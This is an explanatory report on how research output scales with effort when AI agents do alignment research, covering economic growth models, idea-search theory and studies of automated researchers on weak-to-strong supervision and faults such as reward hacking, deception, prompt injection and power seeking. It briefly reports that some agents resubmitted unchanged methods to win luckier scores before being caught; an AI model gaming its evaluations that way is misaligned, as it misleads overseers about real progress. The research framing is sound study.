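# Returns to effort in automated AI alignment and interpretability research

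## What automated safety research is and how returns to effort are measured

Automated safety research is the use of AI agents to study and improve the safety of AI systems. Most of it is alignment or interpretability research. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what people intend. Alignment refers to a system's motives, not its skill or morality. *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, points out that an aligned system can try to meet a request and be too weak to manage it, or can run a phishing campaign for a scammer who asks for one. Interpretability researchers study how models work internally. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic before it produces a word, and these researchers try to work out what the intermediate numbers represent and which of them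 cause a given answer.

An automated researcher is an AI agent, or a team of agents, that proposes ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results with little human direction. An agent here is a language model that works through many steps on its own, using tools to run code, search the web and save files. People still choose the problem. In the RAND Corporation study *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on making a particular system more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for current agents.

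OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a plan to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. The company pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured and set a four-year deadline. The plan included automated searches for both bad behavior and "problematic internals". The team broke up well before the deadline, and Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, now heads alignment science at Anthropic. By late 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using language models to interpret other models and to spot misuse. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that proposed, ran and analyzed their own experiments on one alignment problem. Four months later, a second system worked on ten alignment problems.

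### The research loop

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, describe that second system in enough detail to follow an agent's work. The agent's task is to reduce one known fault in a small language model, such as sycophancy, where the model gives up a true answer because the user believes something else.

Before the loop starts, four "librarian" agents survey the published methods for treating the fault. Five researcher agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel. Each one starts with the survey, a briefing and a leaderboard of everything the group has tried. After searching the web again, it draws up a shortlist of methods in order of promise and describes the first of them in a short paper, which covers the motivation, the training data and the settings. The system freezes the paper before any results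 exist, so the agent cannot revise its reasons after seeing the score. One monitor checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data or copying answers from a stronger model, and another compares the code with the paper. If both approve, the agent trains the small model for about half an hour on one data-center chip and hands it to a separate evaluator for scoring. The agent posts the score and the code to a shared forum, then starts again in a new session, carrying over only a memory file. The loop runs for 48 hours or until the scores stop rising.

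The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

If the untrained model scores 0.60 on a test with a maximum of 1, and the trained model scores 0.80, the method has closed half the gap. Each fault has three to five tests, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the closed fractions, which is zero if any test shows no gain. They repeatedly change the method and keep the changes that raise the measured score, which researchers call hill-climbing.

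In the April system, Anthropic found that requiring a fixed order of steps (ideas, then a plan, then code) hindered the agents. When the agents could choose their own workflow, they tested an idea with small experiments before committing to a resource-intensive one.

A loop like this needs a score that a machine can compute. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such work crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on what counts as a right answer. Fuzzy tasks have no clear criteria. People can still judge some of them easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus, but on hard-to-supervise tasks human judgment is systematically flawed. Alignment researchers constantly face one such task, deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model implies about a large, dangerous one,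 because nobody can safely release a powerful system just to see whether it misbehaves. They instead measure a proxy, an observable stand-in for the property they care about. For example, the closed fraction on a sycophancy test is a proxy for a disposition to tell the truth under pressure.

### What "sustained returns" can mean

Effort consists of agent-hours, computing power for experiments, and human time spent directing and checking the work. Returns to effort are the increase in useful research output that comes from more effort. Returns diminish when each additional unit of effort adds less output than the one before.

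People who ask whether automated research can sustain its returns may be asking different questions. One is whether an agent that has made a hundred attempts at reducing sycophancy in a single project still gains from the next hundred. Another is whether fifty agents working at once learn much more in a week than five. A third is whether a whole field can sustain its returns over a period of years as researchers use up the easy findings. The answers can differ. A project can stall while its field does well, since researchers can move to a new problem, and a field can advance steadily even though extra agents on any one problem add little.

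Experiments can easily conflate these questions. If a lab doubles its number of agents and also lets them run longer, and progress per agent falls, the agents may be duplicating each other's work or the remaining improvements may be harder. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same fixed period, so that only the number of agents changes.

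The average return is total output divided by total effort, while the marginal return is what the next unit of effort adds. The nine agents in Anthropic's April system worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in tokens and model training, an average of $22 an hour. A lab deciding whether to pay for hour 801 needs to know how much the score was still rising at hour 800. A project can have a high average return even if its score has stopped rising. Hourly costs also depend on which inputs are counted. Chen and colleagues put the cost of their agents at roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher, but the $4 covers only the use of the language model.

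Measuring returns to effort also requires deciding what to count as output, since agents can produce any number of papers. Trammell observes that a second copy of a paper adds nothing, because anyone can already use the first, whereas a second copy of a factory doubles production. A near-copy of a paper adds something, but less than an independent paper would. If a hundred overlapping ideas are worth only as much as ten independent ones, their effective number is ten.

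Scores can also rise with more attempts even when the methods do not improve, which looks just like a return to effort. Chen and colleagues report, for each fault, the best score among roughly 150 methods, and they acknowledge that this biases the figure upward. Because every score contains some noise, the highest would be well above the average even if all 150 methods were equally good, and it would tend to climb with each new batch of attempts. Some of the agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score, but the team caught and excluded those runs. The usual remedy is a fresh test on data that played no part in the selection.

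### The research production function

Economists have a compact way to relate research effort to progress, which Charles Jones introduced in the 1990s:

dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of knowledge, dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to it, S is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of knowledge, θ · S^λ · A^(−β). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses this form in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. The important parameters are the exponents λ and β.

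λ (lambda) covers losses from working in parallel. With λ equal to 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. With a lower λ they get in one another's way: two of them try the same idea, or one waits for another's result, or all of them spend the afternoon coordinating.

In the discussion beneath a 2025 forum post, *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one contributor gave 0.4 as about the lowest value of λ they had seen, and believed it came from studies of software engineering. This is weak evidence, so 0.4 is best treated as a pessimistic case. At that value, fifty times the workers gives 50^0.4, or about 4.8 times the pace, and average output per worker drops to just under a tenth of what one worker achieves alone. The marginal return in this function is always λ times the average, so the fiftieth worker adds about 4% of what the first one did. Reaching ten times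 the pace would take more than 300 workers.

The penalty comes from adding researchers, not from making them faster. One researcher working alone at fifty times the normal speed can't duplicate a colleague's work, and can take fifty steps in sequence while an ordinary researcher takes one. This matters a good deal for AI agents because a lab can use computing power to run more copies or, within limits, faster ones.

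Assuming a constant λ is optimistic, even at 0.4. It implies that each doubling of the workforce multiplies the pace of research by about 1.32, however large the workforce already is, whereas Trammell argues that in reality only so many researchers can work usefully at once.

β (beta) covers ideas getting harder to find. It describes how much the existing stock of knowledge slows further growth:

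| Value of β | What a fixed amount of effort adds each year |
|---|---|
| 0 | The same percentage of existing knowledge, however much there is |
| Between 0 and 1 | A falling percentage, but a growing absolute amount |
| 1 | A falling percentage, and the same absolute amount |
| Above 1 | A falling percentage and a shrinking absolute amount |

When β is above zero, knowledge can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only if effort keeps growing too. The growth rate stays constant when S^λ rises as fast as A^β, which happens when knowledge grows at λ/β times the rate of effort. Economists call λ/β the returns to research effort. Epoch AI's best-measured case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers log every test of a proposed change. Epoch AI used those tests as its measure of effort and estimated a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Its median estimates for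 four other areas of software were above 1, but each rests on a single data point. In the simplest models, the ratio also determines whether AI research on AI can be self-reinforcing.

The function is at best a rough guide for automated alignment research because it treats effort as one quantity. Effort here consists of agents, computing power and human checking, and a shortage of one may cancel out the benefit of having plenty of another. In Epoch AI's version of this problem, better software makes thinking cheaper but may not make experiments much cheaper to run.

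### The human baseline

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is the standard reference on how fast returns fall when people do the research. It starts from the identity that growth equals the effective number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so it calculates productivity by dividing the growth of some output by the effective number of researchers working on it. It applies this method to computer chips, crop yields, medical research, individual firms and the US economy as a whole, and finds that research effort rose and research productivity fell in almost every case.

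Their best-known case is Moore's law, which says that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chipmakers kept to that schedule for decades, a steady growth rate of around 35% a year. But doing so now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so growth per researcher has fallen by the same factor. They also found that research effort across the US economy has to double every 13 years to keep economic growth steady. Their ratio λ/β for the whole economy is about 0.32. Epoch AI repeated the exercise and got a median of 0.25, well below its figure for chess software.

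Guzey, Rischel and colleagues object in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that the result depends on how one counts an idea. From the same data on chips and researchers, productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,197-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. The rise is so large under the second definition because the yearly increase in transistors was more than a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971.

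In the production function, a researcher's contribution can shrink as a percentage while growing in absolute terms. The Moore's law figures fall in the range where this happens, since they imply a β of about 0.2 if λ is 1. Bloom and colleagues call their unit a convenient definition and concede that "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?" would in some ways have been a more accurate title.

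A more damaging criticism is that the economists changed the unit from case to case. They used percentage growth for crops, although yields had risen linearly, but years of life saved for medicine, reasoning that life expectancy rises linearly. Guzey and colleagues calculate that a logarithmic measure would have turned the medical decline into a 1.2-fold increase. This undermines the claim that ideas are getting harder to find everywhere. It weakens the chip result much less, since a company that wants to keep doubling density on schedule has to hire the extra researchers however anyone defines an idea.

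In newer evidence, the two measures diverge further and lead to opposite conclusions about whether research is in good health. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked patenting by US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending have risen. Patents are still associated with faster productivity growth in the firms that hold them, about as strongly as before. But the growth that patents don't account for has declined.

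The same choice of unit affects alignment scores. The fraction of a gap closed cannot exceed 1, so gains measured in points must shrink as a method approaches the maximum, even if good ideas are as easy to find as ever. A later improvement from 0.90 to 0.95 is a tenth as large in points as an earlier one from 0 to 0.50, but both halve the remaining gap.

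## The theory of searching for ideas and recombining them

Economists trying to explain why returns to research shrink often model research as a series of random draws. Each draw yields an idea of some quality. The researcher keeps only the best idea found so far, and progress is the increase in its quality. Later work starts from the version Kortum (1997) built in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*. He set out to explain why the number of patents per year had hardly changed for decades, even though American industry had employed more and more researchers and productivity had kept rising. In his model, the pool of undiscovered techniques stays the same. As the best known technique improves, fewer of the undiscovered ones beat it, so researchers need more draws for each advance worth patenting.

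If n ideas are independent draws from the same pool, each is equally likely to be the best, so the latest one sets a record by beating all the earlier ones with probability 1/n. The hundredth idea has a 1% chance of setting a record, however much the ideas in the pool vary in quality. A researcher can expect about five records in the first 100 draws and only 2.3 more in the next 900.

### How the tail of the distribution sets the returns

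The size of each improvement does depend on the pool, and in particular on its upper tail, where the rare excellent ideas are. With an exponential tail, the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is e^(−x), taking the average idea as one unit. This distribution has a convenient property: an idea that beats the record beats it by one unit on average, however high the record already stands. The expected best is therefore the same as the expected number of records:

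expected best of n = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58

That comes to 2.9 for 10 draws, 5.2 for 100 and 7.5 for 1,000. The nth draw adds 1/n, so returns diminish steeply but never reach zero. Once the number of draws is large, each tenfold increase in effort adds about 2.3 units.

The gains from further search are very different with other tails. If idea quality has a ceiling, the gains shrink toward zero as the best idea approaches it. The Pareto distribution is at the other extreme, where the chance that an idea's quality exceeds x is x^(−α) and the best of n draws grows as n^(1/α). With α equal to 2, an idea that breaks the record is on average twice as good as the one it replaces.

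| Distribution of idea quality | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Exponential with mean 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Pareto with α = 2 and minimum 1 | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56.1 |

Even the Pareto row shows diminishing returns in one sense, since ten times the effort gives only about 3.2 times the quality. But a steady percentage increase in effort produces a steady percentage increase in quality, which is what Kortum needed. If the cumulative number of draws grows at rate g, the best technique improves at rate g/α. On this reading, the ratio of 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy would correspond to an α of about 3.

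Nobody observes the quality of undiscovered ideas, so the evidence about the tail of its distribution is indirect. Charles Jones (2022) uses patent counts in *Recipes and Economic Growth*. Kortum's model implies a constant flow of patents, which fitted the data he had, since American inventors received about 40,000 in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year to all inventors. Jones calculates that if each patent were an improvement of the size a Pareto distribution implies, the increase would have raised economic growth eightfold, which did not happen. He concludes that new ideas are typically small improvements, as they would be with a thin tail such as the exponential or the normal. The inference is reasonable but loose, because legal reforms changed what people could patent. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, meant to avoid that problem,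 rose more than twentyfold over a century but was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

If an alignment project is scored by the closed fraction, its score has a ceiling, as in the uniform row of the table. In that row, the gap between the best of n ideas and the ceiling averages 1/(n+1), so drawing ten times as many ideas shrinks the gap about tenfold.

### More combinations than anyone can test

Kortum took the pool of ideas as given, but researchers make many new ideas by combining old ones, which economists call recombination. Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compared this process to an agricultural station that breeds new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. A stock of A ideas contains A(A−1)/2 pairs, and each useful combination joins the stock, so researchers can combine it with other ideas.

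The economist Matt Clancy works through an example in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. A stock of 100 ideas gives 4,950 pairs. If 1% of them are useful, the stock grows to 149 ideas, which creates 6,076 untried pairs. Growth looks modest for several rounds, but there are 1.6 million untried pairs by round 5 and 153 million by round 6. If trying each pair costs $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could have paid for only 21 million a year. From round 6 on, having more untried pairs therefore makes no difference. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the ability to process potential ideas into usable form, much more than the ability to think them up.

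Returns to effort can stay constant even under this limit. Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate Weitzman's model with a chance of success that rises with the money spent on each cross. As the number of crosses grows, spending per cross falls, and so does each one's chance of success. But the expected cost of a useful idea also falls, toward a fixed floor. Near that floor, doubling total spending doubles the number of useful ideas.

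This result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the share of combinations that are useful stays constant as ideas become more complicated, which Clancy points out is not guaranteed. The second is that useful ideas add up, so a hundredth treatment for sycophancy counts as much as the first, even if it works no better than the earlier ones.

Jones removes the second assumption by combining Weitzman's model with Kortum's. He treats an idea as a recipe that can include or omit each of k ingredients, so k ingredients make 2^k recipes. Each recipe's quality is a draw from a thin-tailed distribution, and only the best recipe matters. With an exponential tail the best of n draws grows as ln n, and the logarithm of 2^k is 0.69k. The explosion in recipes and the thinness of the tail cancel out:

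| Ingredients | Recipes | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | About 1 million | 14.4 |
| 30 | About 1 billion | 21.4 |

Each new ingredient adds about 0.69 units to the quality of the best recipe, whether it is the tenth ingredient or the thirtieth. If the number of ingredients grows by a constant percentage a year, so does the quality of the best recipe, even if the distribution of recipe quality has no Pareto tail.

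This balance holds only for some distributions, including the exponential, the normal and several of their relatives. With a lognormal distribution, which has a somewhat thicker tail, growth speeds up without limit. The Gompertz distribution, which demographers use to model human lifespans, has such a thin tail that the best recipe improves only by a fixed amount each year.

The larger difficulty is finding out how good the new recipes are. The tenth ingredient adds 512 of them and the thirtieth adds 537 million. Jones acknowledges this problem but argues that people can dismiss most bad recipes at a glance. When an early seminar discussed the number of possible combinations, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream. Jones also points out that chess grandmasters often find the best move without examining every line of play. And in the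 simplest version of the model, the number of record-setting recipes per researcher stays constant, so each researcher has a manageable number to study closely.

These replies work only if the glance takes almost no effort. Clancy explains why progress slows otherwise. If quality is normally distributed, a researcher needs about two tries to beat an average idea, six to beat one that is one standard deviation above average, and more than 3 million to beat one that is five standard deviations above. The number of candidates required for steady progress grows faster than exponentially, while resources for evaluation can grow exponentially at best.

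In automated alignment research, testing a recipe often takes a lot of compute. Chen and colleagues' agents needed half an hour of chip time per method. At that rate, testing every recipe from 20 ingredients would take one chip about 60 years, and 30 ingredients would take 61,000 years. If researchers can test only a fixed number of recipes, having more to choose from doesn't help by itself, and the best result again rises with the logarithm of the number of tests.

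### How people and machines search

People have never searched by brute force. Jones and Clancy both quote the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that sterile combinations do not even come to an inventor's mind. In the exponential model, a researcher whose ideas all come from the top tenth of the pool can expect a best result 2.3 units higher, the same gain as from running ten times as many tests. If the ideas come from the top hundredth, the gain is 4.6. A researcher with that much research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments are worth running, can expect a best result of 8.2 from 20 experiments, compared with 7.5 for a machine that runs 1,000 experiments on ideas picked at random.

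A person's judgment is limited by what they know, though, and each person knows a shrinking share of their field. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in 2009. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) cites two signs of it: people earn their doctorates at older ages, and they work in larger teams because each member has to specialize more narrowly. In the paper's model, a researcher in a field of A ideas has access to A^φ of them, with φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, a researcher can reach 100 ideas in a field of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 in a field of a million, or 0.1%.

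A team of m people who know different things has access to m times as many ideas as one person, and the number of possible combinations rises much faster than m. The more their knowledge overlaps, the fewer ideas each extra member adds, and with complete overlap the team has no more ideas to combine than one person does.

Unlike a human researcher, a language model trained on text from many fields has a large φ without decades of study, and it can find a paper in an unfamiliar specialty in seconds. But copies of one model start with the same knowledge, so running a hundred copies adds attempts without adding the variety of knowledge that a hundred human specialists would bring from their different educations.

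Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI could help a researcher by finding relevant knowledge, which raises φ, or by predicting which combinations of ideas will be valuable. They represent this predictive power with a separate parameter, θ. When θ is zero, a researcher's discoveries are proportional to the number of ideas within reach. A researcher who starts with a working method and varies one element at a time, as hill-climbing agents often do, should follow this pattern. When θ is positive, discoveries grow exponentially with that number, because the researcher can identify good combinations far from anything already known.

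The paper's long-run results depend on the assumption that θ falls back to zero as knowledge accumulates, on the grounds that complexity eventually becomes too great for any tool to handle. Under this assumption, better prediction speeds up discovery only temporarily, while better access to knowledge raises the growth rate permanently. If θ instead settled slightly above zero, growth would accelerate without bound.

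The argument for the assumption is that there are too many possible combinations to check them all. Clancy notes that 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. But a model that has learned why some combinations fail can still predict well and skip most of them, much as Poincaré did. The theory assumes an answer to the empirical question of how far such learning can go.

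### The costs of generating, predicting and testing

*Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) focuses on the cost of searching the space rather than its size. A predictive model, which may be a scientist's intuition or an AI system, gives each candidate a probability of success. The researcher tests candidates from most to least promising and stops at the first success or when the next candidate's expected value is less than the cost of testing it.

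Suppose a success is worth $100,000 and a test costs $5,000. A candidate with less than a 5% chance of success is not worth testing. With a crude predictor, ten candidates all appear to have a 10% chance. A researcher who tests them one at a time and stops at the first success will succeed 65% of the time and run 6.5 tests on average. With a sharper predictor, the researcher learns that two of the ten have a 40% chance and the other eight only 2.5%. The researcher then tests at most two, succeeds 64% of the time and runs 1.6 tests on average. The expected profit rises from about $33,000 to $56,000, almost entirely because the researcher runs fewer tests.

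Better prediction can also increase the number of tests worth running. Suppose a hundred candidates all appear to have a 3% chance of success, which is too low to justify the money for a test. If a better predictor identifies five of them as having a 20% chance, those five become worth testing.

The order of testing matters too. If two candidates have the same expected value and take the same effort to test, the researcher should first try the one with the lower chance of success and the bigger payoff. If it succeeds, the search can end early, and if it fails, the safer candidate is still available. An agent that always picks the method most likely to produce some improvement would test the two in the wrong order.

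In this model, the candidates already exist as points in a space of molecules or computer programs. An automated researcher instead has to generate each idea, then predict how good it is and test it, and each step takes separate effort. Language models have made generating ideas much easier, but how much this helps depends on how much effort prediction and testing take.

A hypothetical project has $10,000 to spend on generating and testing ideas whose quality follows an exponential distribution. Each test costs $50. Generating an idea also costs $50 at first, but the cost later falls to 5 cents. The project can also pay 95 cents per idea for a prediction of its quality. A good predictor reliably identifies the top tenth of ideas, so the project tests only those.

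| Situation | Ideas generated | Ideas tested | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 ideas, no prediction | 100 | 100 | 5.2 |
| $50 ideas, good predictor | About 170 | 17 | 5.7 |
| 5-cent ideas, no prediction | 199 | 199 | 5.9 |
| 5-cent ideas, good predictor | About 1,660 | 166 | 8.0 |
| 5-cent ideas, predictor no better than chance | About 1,660 | 166 | 5.7 |

Making ideas a thousand times cheaper only doubles the number of tests and improves the best result by only 0.7. Good prediction alone improves it by about the same amount, because the project has to pay $50 for each idea it discards. Cheaper ideas and good prediction together improve it by 2.8. A worthless predictor is slightly worse than none, because the project pays for predictions but still tests a random selection of ideas.

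With cheap ideas and a good predictor, testing takes up about $8,300 of the $10,000, so making ideas even cheaper would achieve almost nothing. Either cutting the cost of a test to $5 or using a predictor that could pick out the top hundredth of ideas would raise the expected best to 9.4. Agrawal and colleagues similarly conclude, more generally, that the gains from AI may not appear without substantial investment in testing capacity.

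### Where the assumptions break down

The best-of-n figures all assume that draws are independent. Jones acknowledges that recipes sharing many ingredients may have correlated quality. He expects his results to hold if the correlation fades quickly enough that blocks of similar recipes can be treated as single draws. Automated researchers are very likely to violate the independence assumption, because agents that share a model, a briefing and a leaderboard tend to have overlapping ideas.

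How much overlap between ideas reduces the returns to effort depends on whether the overlap grows as agents produce more ideas. If 1,000 ideas have an effective number of 100, the expected best is 5.2 instead of 7.5. As long as the ratio stays at ten to one, the loss stays at 2.3 units, and the next tenfold increase in effort adds as much as before. If the agents repeat themselves more as they produce more ideas, the effective number levels off, and so do the returns.

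Dependence between ideas can also help. Prediction works only because similar candidates tend to have similar results, so testing one gives information about similar ones. Hill-climbing uses this by testing small changes to the best method so far, which can have a much better chance of improving on it than the 1/n chance for independent ideas. It stalls when every small change makes the method worse, even if larger changes would produce a much better one.

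Agrawal and colleagues also assume in their 2023 model that a test never passes a bad candidate. They explain in a footnote how to relax this assumption by subtracting the harm from false passes. If one in ten passing candidates is bad, and a bad one does nine times as much harm as a good one does good, passing candidates are worth nothing on average. Safety research can come close to this case, because a faulty method that passes may end up in a deployed system.

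Picking the best of many noisy scores can introduce a large bias. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution and the scoring error varies just as much. The top scorer among 1,000 ideas will appear to be 4.6 standard deviations above average but will really be about 2.3 above. If the scores were exact, the top scorer would be 3.2 above. Repeated tests can shrink this error on crisp tasks, but they don't average out the systematic errors of hard-to-supervise tasks, where a wider search finds more ideas that benefit from the same mistake.

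The last assumption is that the space of ideas stays fixed. This is fairly accurate for a single project in which agents try to improve one small model on an unchanging set of tests, and it implies that returns to such a project will run out. It is less accurate for a whole field. In *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, an earlier version of his theory, Kortum (1994) suggested letting discoveries shift the distribution from which later researchers draw ideas. Jones keeps the distribution fixed but lets discoveries become ingredients in later ideas, so the smartphone could not be invented until the telephone and the semiconductor existed.

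Automated researchers could break this assumption to their own advantage, for example by inventing a measurement that makes a new class of methods possible. That is much less certain than their ability to recombine published methods. *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2024) questions whether recombination theory justifies the widespread belief that AI will automate discovery by exploring combinations efficiently. In Jones's model, a new ingredient doubles the number of recipes, but the best recipe improves only if researchers have the resources to find the good ones.

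## How far automated researchers improve a measurable alignment problem

Search theory predicts that gains shrink as attempts accumulate, but the rate depends on a distribution of ideas that nobody can observe. Two Anthropic studies from 2026 provide measured curves of these gains. In both, people chose a problem with a score and left agents to raise the score. People therefore designed the benchmarks, which Cotton-Barratt thinks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research.

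### A weak teacher and a strong student

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's April system in full. Its nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise systems smarter than themselves.

The teacher was a language model with 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people would prefer. The teacher often gets this wrong, so a student that copies its labels faithfully also copies its mistakes. A good training method draws out what the student could already work out for itself. The score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

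PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75% using only the teacher's labels has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents started from the researchers' code. After five days and 800 agent-hours of work, the agents' best method scored 0.97.

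The difference is large, but the agents had several advantages. If the two people worked eight-hour days, they worked about 112 hours in total, a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which guides the search and so inflates the final score.

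Selection alone is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because several different methods did well. One of the simplest, which scored 0.68, trains the student on the labels the teacher is most confident about, then continues more gently on all of them. Another scored 0.78 by estimating when the teacher tends to be wrong and combining its labels with the student's predictions from before training. A more elaborate method, which scored 0.93, finds a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates true from false and uses it to decide which labels to trust. The researchers had expected many of these directions to fail, so in this case running the experiments was a better guide than their research taste.

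Wen and colleagues worried that the agents would raise their scores by accumulating tricks that worked on only one dataset. The methods did become more complicated as scores rose early in the search, but later the scores kept rising while complexity hardly changed. The agents often tested which components mattered by removing them one at a time, and this probably helped keep the methods simple.

The curve cannot show what another 800 hours would have added. At a PGR of 0.97, only 0.03 of the gap remained, so PGR had little room to rise even if the agents still had good ideas.

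### Different starting points

Each of the nine agents began with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data. When the researchers ran nine agents without assigned directions, the team progressed more slowly and finished with a lower score. Anthropic still puts that score at almost triple the human baseline, which implies a little under 0.69.

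The unassigned agents soon converged on a few approaches, especially self-training, in which the student learns from its own predictions. Wen and colleagues measured this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculating the Shannon entropy of the distribution. Entropy is zero when all the ideas belong to the same family and rises as they spread more evenly. It fell quickly among the unassigned agents and stayed high among those given directions.

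Giving agents distinct research directions looks like an easy way to get more from the same number of agents. But the evidence comes from one team with distinct directions and one without, so some of the difference could be luck.

More detailed guidance led to worse results in development runs, which were not repeated at full scale. In these runs, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, heavily weighted toward self-training. Many of the ideas sounded principled but did not work. An agent that develops its ideas as it goes can drop such an approach after a small experiment gives discouraging results.

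The researchers also compared the agents with evolutionary search, an older technique that keeps and mutates ideas according to their scores alone. If a good idea scores badly because training became unstable, evolutionary search may abandon it. An agent can read the training log, fix the setting and try again. A failure can therefore raise the chance that the next attempt succeeds, so the attempts are not independent.

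### Transfer to other tasks and to production

The researchers tested two of the methods on checking math solutions and computer code. They allowed new settings but no changes to the methods. The best chat method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgment, which is much weaker on code.

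The 0.94 on math is better evidence than the original 0.97 because the math data was not used to choose the method. The results on code show that a method can depend on a condition that holds in the setting where the agents found the method but may not hold elsewhere.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced an improvement of only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues identify the method tested as the one that combines the teacher's labels with the student's own opinion, which had scored 0.78 on chat. The trial therefore doesn't show how the method that scored 0.97 would perform in production. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reported that the winning method's effect had vanished in production, and Anthropic also calls the tested method the agents' most effective.

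That method needs the untrained model to have fairly clear preferences between responses, and on the production data its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they measured those preferences badly, because they tried only a forced choice between A and B. This one failed trial is the study's only evidence about a production model, and it does not support the idea that a high PGR on small models predicts a gain on large ones.

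### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues applied their August system to a wider set of problems, ten faults in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The faults include obeying an instruction hidden in a document (prompt injection) and exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking).

Because the score is a geometric mean, it penalizes uneven methods. On sycophancy, which had three tests, the winning method closed 68% of the gap on one and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed less than 10% on the third. The evaluator also rejects any method that makes the model clearly worse at math, general knowledge or following instructions.

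Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the original version of their paper, charted the results for each fault:

| Fault | Gap closed by the best method | Methods tried | Human ideas | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 44 | 5 | 0.0 |
| Deception | 82% | 163 | 6 | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 151 | 3 | 2.8 |
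| Jailbreaks | 67% | 152 | 7 | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 170 | 4 | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 209 | None | – |
| Power seeking | 41% | 162 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | 200 | None | – |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 188 | None | – |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 221 | 4 | 7.4 |

The average is 59%. Which problem the agents work on matters far more than how many attempts they make. They nearly eliminated measured reward hacking in 44 attempts but closed only a quarter of the gap on sycophancy in 221.

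For each of the ten faults, the researchers held back one benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the agents' methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke the fault over several turns of conversation, and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The methods improved the audit score for almost every fault. The audits are the cleanest evidence because the researchers used the held-out benchmarks to decide which of the leading methods to audit, but made no choices based on audit scores.

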